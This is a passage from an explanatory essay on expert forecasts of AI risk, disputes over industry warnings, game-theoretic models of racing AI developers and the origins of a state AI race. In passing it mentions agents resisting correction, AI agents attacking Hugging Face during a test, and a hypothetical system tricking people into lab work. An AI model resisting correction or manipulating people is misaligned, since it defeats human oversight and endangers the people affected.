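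Only the 2017, 2022 and 2023 dates for "every task" are directly comparable. The expected date hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The later 2026 date doesn't necessarily show that expectations moved back, because the standard was different and the panel also included economists and policy researchers. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that such AI would exist before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that it would exist by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 was roughly 40%.

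These surveys are better evidence of what researchers believed than of when human-level AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that optimists about the field may be more likely to respond, and that small changes in wording produce very different results. In the 2023 survey, for example, the researchers' date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though such machines could presumably do every job.

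Even so, very few researchers seem to have shared Ng's expectation of hundreds or thousands of years. Most thought human-level machines would probably arrive within the lifetime of a child born that year. Some now think AI could speed up its own development. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Interviewees at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

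### How likely did they think a catastrophe was?

Forecasts of human extinction are much harder to check than forecasts of what machines will do, which can fail or succeed within a few years. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of the researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The average is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey with a median of 10%, but a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

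The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. When researchers asked a version of the question to attendees of a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median answer was about 50%.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientists have to make claims that others can prove or disprove. This is a fair criticism of the number, because humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't refute Hubinger, who would have expected survival in most cases. But people have to make decisions about rare disasters without a record of past ones, and declining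 to give a number doesn't make the risk zero. Individual steps towards a catastrophe, such as agents resisting correction, are easier to test than the overall probability.

### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that people were misreading what AI had achieved. When a person does a task well, we can safely assume a good deal about what else she can do, but Brooks thought people were wrong to assume the same about machines. Someone who can tell us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell us roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people eat them. A program of that time could produce the caption without being able to answer either question.

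This directly challenged the kind of evidence Altman relied on, since he had named photo captioning as one of the impressive results of early 2015. Brooks had written in 2014 that, with great luck, researchers might build AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Etzioni made the related complaint that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", though a program may be extremely good at something and still do nothing until a person asks.

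Bostrom and Russell could accept all of this, because they were arguing about future machines. Brooks's distinction bears on how soon such machines will arrive, and he was too pessimistic about that. Language models now easily answer the Frisbee questions and a vast range of others that nobody prepared them for. Developers also added the autonomy Etzioni thought was missing, because customers wanted agents that could finish a job without constant instructions.

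Brooks's distinction is still useful, though. METR's measurements suggest that a model that can finish some very long tasks may not be dependable on short ones. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also trained in microbiology, applies similar reasoning to the fear that an AI system will make a deadly virus. He told Scripps News that building one depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that the attempt fails if one piece is out of place. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

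The 2025 trial with novices supports Xing on that year's models but provides little evidence about Larsen's hypothetical system. A system also doesn't need broad competence to do damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so partly because they misunderstood the test they were taking. Brooks's argument is therefore a better answer to stories of a machine takeover than to warnings about accidents.

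### Zuckerberg, Musk and the more pressing matters

On 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk spoke to the state governors, a viewer of an online Q&A asked Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg about Musk's fears. Zuckerberg said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". He expected AI to improve people's lives in many ways in the next five to ten years. He said that anyone who argued against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of disease. Musk replied on Twitter two days later that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

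Musk's reply didn't address the argument, which is a serious one. If AI can prevent crashes and catch diseases early, any delay will lead to deaths. The argument applies to Musk, who had just suggested that companies pause until regulators were satisfied, but hardly to the 2015 open letter, whose signatories asked only for research.

Dafoe and Russell had answered a similar complaint from Etzioni the year before. They compared it to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they are forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity. The comparison counters the idea that studying a danger means opposing the technology. But it also supports Zuckerberg's worry about delay, because safety rules did make reactors slower and more expensive to build.

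Neglecting safety can cause delays too. Eight months after the dispute, Uber's experimental car killed Elaine Herzberg, and Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months.

Ng objected that the alarm drew attention away from job losses. He told an audience in January 2015 that the worst case was widespread unemployment rather than killer robots, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work*. By 2017 he was arguing that people used the hype about evil AI to "whitewash" the more serious problem of job losses, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports.

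In *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Warnings could still draw legislators' time and research money away from those harms, since both are more limited than the public's capacity for worry.

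Experts don't divide neatly into those who worry about present harms and those who worry about future ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the five harms they expected to be most severe by 2030 included false information and the centralisation of power as well as dangerous capabilities and weapons. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, although the study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is far short of extinction.

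President Obama took a middle position in an interview with *Wired* in October 2016. He said he had told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", and to worry more about hostile people breaking into systems. He wanted the government to fund research, regulate lightly at first, and add rules as the technology matured, and he joked that someone should stay close to the power cord. He was right about which threat would come first, since the espionage campaign that used Claude came a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

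### Who gains from the warnings?

A warning can benefit whoever gives it. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising how powerful it is. Governments may respond with rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and investors may pay more for a company they believe is about to build something extraordinary.

The charge of self-interest does not fit the best-known speakers of 2014 very well. Hawking had no AI company, and Musk did not co-found OpenAI until the end of 2015, when it was a non-profit. The charge became much more plausible once the people giving warnings were selling the technology.

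David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has pressed the charge of self-serving alarm hardest against Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's admiring account, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), reports that in May 2025 he called loss of control and job losses "legitimate things to worry about" but said they had been hyped to a level "that there's simply no evidence for". That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to bend regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. By August 2026 he was calling the proposed system of testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

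Mandatory testing does burden small companies more than large ones. A $10 million test would be trivial for Anthropic, whose latest quarterly sales were $17 billion, but ruinous for a start-up with $20 million in the bank. However, Amodei's proposal covers only models above a certain size, and a company that can pay to train such a model can usually pay to test it. Developers of large open-weight models have more reason to complain, since they give away the models that the test would delay.

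After Amodei called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead". In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that their companies set the pace themselves and needed nobody's permission. If they refused to slow down without the regulation they wanted, he said, people would know that the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture.

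This is a good challenge, because restraint is harder than talk. But a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone because it fears a less careful rival would take the lead. Sacks recognises this fear when the rival is Chinese. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he told CBS News the next day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

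Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks also suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the company of gambling with people's lives, was "orchestrated". Coxon had written that "this is not a marketing stunt", and NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested. A marketing campaign also wouldn't explain why people outside the companies agree with Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*,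 favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* made a different accusation on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed its shares. It says the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to court investors, and has weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules. The signatories include Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, as well as Tegmark, Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that led the effort, reports more than 1,000 signatories in *AISN #86*.

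Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger, while many of the signatories think the danger is real and Anthropic is adding to it. Their statement is therefore evidence about the company's conduct but gives no reason to dismiss its warnings. On lobbying, Sacks says Anthropic wants too much regulation, while the Center for AI Safety alleges that it tried to weaken bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Both could be true if the company wants rules that suit it. The complaint about pledges has firmer support, because in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate.

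*Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion and that the price closed 17% above the offer on the first day. Investors bought the shares even though the prospectus warned of existential risks, but this doesn't show that the warning attracted them. Securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, and Anthropic's quarterly sales had grown more than twelvefold in a year, which is reason enough to want the shares.

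Anthropic's defenders can point to sacrifices it has made. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic's Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant's Worst Enemy—Itself*, Amodei says the company risked sales by holding back a model, and turns away qualified applicants who don't seem to care enough about the public benefit. It also fought the US Department of Defense over limits on the use of Claude, though the dispute doesn't seem to have slowed its growth much. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, each of its seven founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion. They have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion. The Center for AI Safety says these donations could discourage safety researchers from criticising the company, since many of them depend on such money.

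The critics have financial interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, and the statement's signatories include the founders of rival AI businesses. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave few people who understand the technology. It makes more sense to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on a company's word. Hugging Face, for example, was the first to disclose the July attack, and the news was bad publicity for OpenAI.

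### Claims and outcomes

| Claim | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do productive safety work yet (Ng, 2015) | Capability | Wrong; researchers had a programme of experiments by 2016 |
| Dangerous AI may be hundreds or thousands of years away (Ng, 2015) | Capability | Undecided, but far later than most researchers expect |
| No superintelligence within ten years (Etzioni's respondents, 2016) | Capability | Correct |
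| Machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely soon (Stanford panel, 2016) | Capability | Doubtful since agents began to work for hours or days |
| AI performs tasks without the competence a person would have (Brooks, 2017) | Capability | His examples are out of date; uneven reliability remains |
| AI will bring many improvements to people's lives in five to ten years (Zuckerberg, 2017) | Benefit | The ten years end in July 2027 |
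| AI is not an imminent threat to humanity (Stanford panel, 2016) | Catastrophe | Correct for the ten years since |
| Full AI could end the human race (Hawking, 2014) | Catastrophe | Has not occurred; he gave no date |
| More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade (Hubinger, 2026) | Catastrophe | Has not occurred; survival until 2036 would not refute it |
| Talk of catastrophe hides present harms (Ng, 2017) | Side effect of warnings | Not supported for public concern; little evidence about laws or funding |
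| Anthropic's warnings are a strategy to capture regulation (Sacks, 2025) | Motive | Unproven; the company could gain from rules it supports |

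## Why would competing developers neglect safety?

A developer may neglect safety even if it believes that AI is dangerous, because it keeps most of the reward for being first while everyone shares the extra risk. Musk made a version of this argument to the state governors in 2017, and mathematical models help show when it holds. Competition harms safety most when the race is close and the developers would hate to lose to each other. It does less harm when they fear a disaster enough to hold back, or can see that their rivals are holding back too.

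### The undercutting problem

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

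Building a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival builds one, each losing team gets 1 - *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. Bova, Müller and Harack explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The leader can win, but only if it doesn't spend so much on safety that the runner-up overtakes it:

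1. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets 1 - *e* when the leader's AI is safe, which is worth (1 - *e*)*s* on average.
2. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* - *D*. It then wins, and its victory is worth about *s* - *D* on average.
3. Overtaking gains it nothing as long as *s* - *D* is at most (1 - *e*)*s*, which is the same as saying that *s* is at most *D*/*e*.
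4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2, the result depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's payoff, whether or not it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

If the leader in the middle row tried a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level of just under 0.4. That is better than the 0.3 the runner-up would get by losing, so it would overtake, and the leader would have to lower its safety level in response.

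The worst case is when neither team has a lead. If there is any enmity between them, each takes fewer precautions than the other until neither takes any and disaster is certain. Yet if both chose full safety and left the winner to chance, each would get 0.75 on average at an enmity of 0.5. Neither team can secure this result alone, because a team that chooses full safety loses to one that chooses slightly less.

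Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the two most capable teams are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formula in Armstrong and colleagues gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five.

These percentages aren't forecasts. High enmity is hard to believe if the disaster kills everyone, because a team with an enmity of 0.5 would have to consider a rival's safe success half as bad as its own extinction. Few executives would say that about another company. High enmity is more believable if the disaster is smaller, such as an accident that ruins the industry, or if a team expects a winning rival to dominate it, as a government might. Teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their choices are. A real team that underestimates the danger could cut safety without any enmity.

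One remedy is to reduce enmity by making losing less painful. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which every developer promises to give a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If developers promise half, and value the good causes as much as their own profits, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.25. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can then maintain a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The clause has to bind every developer, but a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to ignore the courts. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019 by capping its investors' returns, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

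### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

The 2013 model's most surprising result is that information can be dangerous. The table applies its formulas to two teams. When capabilities vary over a wider range, the more capable team has a bigger natural advantage, and cutting corners on safety matters less.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
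|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, may be far ahead or far behind, and in either case cutting safety would add danger without changing who wins. Once it sees a rival just behind it, it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. In the last column, contrary to the general pattern, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own. But Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is always the safest of the three.

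In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms decide at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Both firms are safe while neither goes beyond what safety research can handle. Once either does, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

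A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Firms can race, which means always going at full speed, or pace themselves, which means going no faster than safety research. In the simplest case, the danger is the same however far a firm has gone beyond the safe level, and the outcome depends on the rate at which disasters strike:

| Disaster rate | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 | What two firms that start level do |
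|---|---|---|
| Below (1 - *g*)(*α* - *β*) | Below 0.5 | They can't sustain pacing |
| Between the two thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | They race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 - *g*)*α* | Above 1 | They can sustain pacing, and constant racing is unstable |

At low risk, even firms that trusted each other would earn more if both raced. At intermediate risk, both would prefer to slow down, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. At high risk, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because a period without danger is worth more than the lead it gives up.

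Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm then gains very little speed by racing. This makes restraint easier to sustain, which is another reason for the safety research that the 2015 open letter requested.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, some time after building it. A cheat can race unnoticed throughout that delay. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the cheat has a lead that it never has to give back. In the middle range, firms can therefore keep to the pace only if the delay is short enough. With the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a disaster rate of 0.75, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.27 units of time under their formula. If the disaster rate is 0.9, it is about 0.61, because a firm that expects more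 danger has less to gain from cheating. Above the upper threshold, firms can keep to the pace however long the delay, and below the lower one they can't do so even if there is almost no delay.

The two models disagree because observing a rival's capability reveals different things in each. In the 2013 model, a team can't change its capability, so observing it shows how close the race is but not whether the team has behaved well. Each team also chooses only once, so nobody can respond to a rival's choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability is the sum of a firm's past choices, so a sudden jump reveals that a firm has sped up. Both firms hold back because they fear the other would respond by racing.

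Competing developers would therefore be safest if they could check each other's conduct without learning exactly how close the race is. Outside evaluators working inside a company might make this possible by confirming that it is keeping to an agreed pace and publishing little else. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay before rivals learn what a company is doing. But a company's position in the race would be hard to hide for long, because anyone who knows where it started and how fast it is moving can work out roughly where it is.

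### When developers copy what works

The firms in these models calculate their best strategy, whereas real firms often copy whoever seems to be winning. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues simulate 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to imitate strategies that earn more. Some always act safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers go 1.5 times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out all their earnings.

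Suppose the race is short, so the final prize matters far more than anything earned on the way, and an unsafe developer suffers a setback with probability *p*. If everyone is unsafe, they all finish 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 - *p*. The group does better with everyone safe if 1.5(1 - *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 33%.

Safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is much higher than this. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, an unsafe developer wins three times as much on average as a safe one, before allowing for speed and setbacks. Safety therefore spreads only if 3 × 1.5(1 - *p*) is less than 1, or *p* is above 78%.

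Han and colleagues call the range from 33% to 78% the dilemma zone, because developers would do better if they were all safe but imitation makes them unsafe. Copying an unsafe opponent's last move doesn't help much in a short race, because the opponent is already ahead. In a very long race, where developers earn more along the way than from the final prize, the safe and copying strategies do much better.

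Rules that enforce safety help inside the dilemma zone. Above it, developers are already safe, and below it, the rules would slow them down for too little benefit. Benefit here is the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues also modelled setbacks that harm other competitors and found similar results, but they didn't count effects on anyone outside the race. A rule that makes developers worse off could still be worthwhile for everyone else.

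### What people did in a race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved it forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and usually paid more right away. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

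The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

These rules strongly reward cutting corners a little. In a nine-round game with a 90% maximum risk and an opponent who is always safe, a player who is also always safe ends with 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins by half a step and faces only a 10% chance of a setback, so she expects about 99 points. A player who makes only unsafe choices expects about 12. The single unsafe choice closely resembles undercutting in the 2013 model.

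People chose unsafe development 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose it less often at 90%. In a group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, the figure was 64%. Contrary to their other main prediction, people's general willingness to gamble did not predict how they played.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, a player's odds of doing the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. A player who was otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose the unsafe one about 65% to 70% of the time.

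The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step a player was behind in one analysis, which was narrowly significant (p = 0.048). In another analysis, the increase was about a quarter and was not significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated relationship reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish causes.

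The players were also strangers competing for £2, and nobody outside the game could be hurt. The experiment gives fair evidence that people match a rival's unsafe behaviour, which Fudenberg, Koh and Han also assume in their models, but little evidence that falling behind makes companies reckless.

### How much does competition speed things up?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published by the economist Li Gan in November 2026, tries to quantify the effect of competition on safety. In its model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate the engineering side of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

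Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also adjusts the model so that racing companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable. His result is therefore the difference the common rule makes under these assumptions.

The difference comes from how a company weighs a month's delay. Under the common rule, the only cost of delay is that profits arrive later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing company counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the other two companies bear the rest. It therefore demands three times as much safety in return for the month, or 0.75%. The delay also gives its rivals a better chance at a prize that makes up half the industry's value, which adds another 7.5%. Altogether a racing company accepts the delay only if it reduces the total hazard by about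 8.3%, or 33 times as much as the common rule requires. (Hazard here is a cumulative rate, and for small risks a fall of 1% is close to one percentage point off the chance of catastrophe.)

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, competition for the prize explains about 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The rest comes from companies ignoring the danger they impose on each other. If the chance is 25%, competition for the prize explains only 44% of the gap. The split depends heavily on this chance, which nobody knows.

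The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, cutting its share of computing power from 50% to 0.06%. If the companies would accept a delay of no more than a year, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Gan also considers what happens if one company slows to that strict level by itself. In Gan's model, its two rivals slow down somewhat too, rather than speeding up to take advantage, and put 35% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring, but the company that acts alone gives up most of its chance at the prize.

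### What holds companies back

Real companies answer to customers, courts and employees, who hardly appear in these models. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield recognised that market forces, liability law and regulation can all push companies towards safety, but argued that competition could still lead AI companies to invest too little in it.

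Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm that it would have to pay for. This works for an accident like the crash in Tempe, where the victim and the company responsible are easy to identify. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. To the shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a disaster that costs the world $2 trillion is no worse than one that costs $200 trillion, since either would bankrupt the company. A disaster that killed everyone would also leave nobody to sue.

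Customers may leave a careless company for a more careful rival, but only if they find out about the carelessness. They can see a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but not how a company tests its models before release. The attack on Hugging Face became public because the victim disclosed it.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also have a reason to keep their word. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year while both keep a safety agreement. If one breaks it, that company earns 5 in the first year, and both earn 1 a year afterwards because the agreement has collapsed. If there is always a probability *q* that the competition will continue for another year, a company can expect to earn more overall by breaking the agreement only when *q* is below one half. In most industries, companies expect to compete for decades, so they have good reason to keep such agreements. An AI company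 has little reason to protect its rivals' trust if it believes that the first to build a superintelligence will win for good and that the race is nearly over.

Askell and her colleagues suggested ways to make cooperation more likely, such as joint research on safety and more openness to outside oversight. They also noted that companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other, share the gains, and lose little if a partner fails to cooperate. Most of these conditions have a counterpart in the models. For example, sharing the gains reduces enmity, and oversight makes cheating easier to detect.

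### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders claim competition can also improve safety. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that responsible practices attract good employees, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

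The 2013 model assumes that every bit of safety slows a team by the same amount, so it leaves out safety practices that also help a company compete. If a practice helps a company hire better researchers, the gain in capability may outweigh the lost speed, and competitors then have a selfish reason to copy it. This argument works well for practices that barely slow the work or are popular with staff, but badly for those that would lose a company its lead, such as holding back a finished model for six months.

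Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread between developers. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safeguards to the capabilities of its models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman said that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. But rivals might have adopted these policies anyway, under pressure from governments and their own staff. The account of the recruits comes only from the head of the company that benefits from it.

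Amodei concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also acknowledges that staying ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but makes the whole field move faster. Whether Anthropic has reduced the overall danger depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

### Two promises under pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a promise designed to counter the pressure to race. In its Charter, published in April 2018 when it was still a non-profit, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building general AI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

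By the standards of the 2013 model, this is a very good promise. It removes a team from the race when the race is most dangerous, and it reduces enmity, because a company willing to help its rival win can't mind losing very much. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and a company that is falling behind has an incentive to conclude that its rival isn't close enough or doesn't share its values.

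Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the help OpenAI promised in its Charter. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and it has since become one of OpenAI's closest rivals. OpenAI still competes with it and has not publicly said that the Charter's conditions apply to Anthropic or anyone else. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since nobody can say with confidence that any company has an even chance of building general AI within two years. But a promise only slows a race if rivals believe it, and one with such vague conditions can do little to reassure them.

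Anthropic made a more concrete promise in its 2023 policy, which was to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The new condition closely resembles the formula *s* = *D*/*e*, in which a leader's level of safety is proportional to its lead. The old policy required Anthropic to be safe however close its rivals were, and the model predicts that a company in a tight race will not keep such a promise. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

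Gan estimates that one company's restraint brings only about a quarter of the possible benefit, which partly supports the familiar argument that pausing alone just helps a less careful rival. But a quarter of a very large benefit is still large, and in his model the rivals slow down too. The argument also suits a company with investors to satisfy, so the change in policy doesn't show whether concern about rivals or pressure from investors mattered more.

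Based on these models, we should expect promises that bind only one company to fail. Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to leave a windfall clause, even after learning who was ahead, because the clause would take effect only if all their competitors had joined. Neither OpenAI's promise nor Anthropic's required anything of anyone else. Yet both companies delayed some of their own work in 2026, during a close race, which we would not expect from the 2013 model. Such delays are possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model if the companies had come to believe that the danger to themselves was high enough.

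## Why do states race, and could they verify an agreement to slow down?

States race to build AI because each fears what its rivals would do with a lead. A government that expects its rivals to keep going has little reason to slow down, even if it thinks AI is dangerous. An agreement could reduce this fear if each side could check that the other was complying. Inspectors could probably track the huge clusters of chips that train today's most capable models, but software improves every year, which lets a violator do more with fewer chips. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about risks and incidents, but neither has agreed to limit how fast it develops AI.

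### How the idea of a race took hold

On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, such as small armed drones that hunt for people who fit a description. Hawking, Musk, Russell and LeCun signed it. The signatories argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare or expensive materials. They warned that if one major power developed them, others would follow, and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for warlords and terrorists. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". This demand was firmer than those in the institute's January letter, but it covered only one type of weapon and would not have restricted AI research.

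By 2017 people were talking about a race for AI in general. In May of that year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player in a match in China. Two months later China's government published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set goals for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for safety assessments, laws and ethical rules, but foreign commentators mostly discussed the 2030 target.

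On 1 September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share what it learned. Three days later Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo". He thought an AI system might start the war if it calculated that striking first was the most likely way to win.

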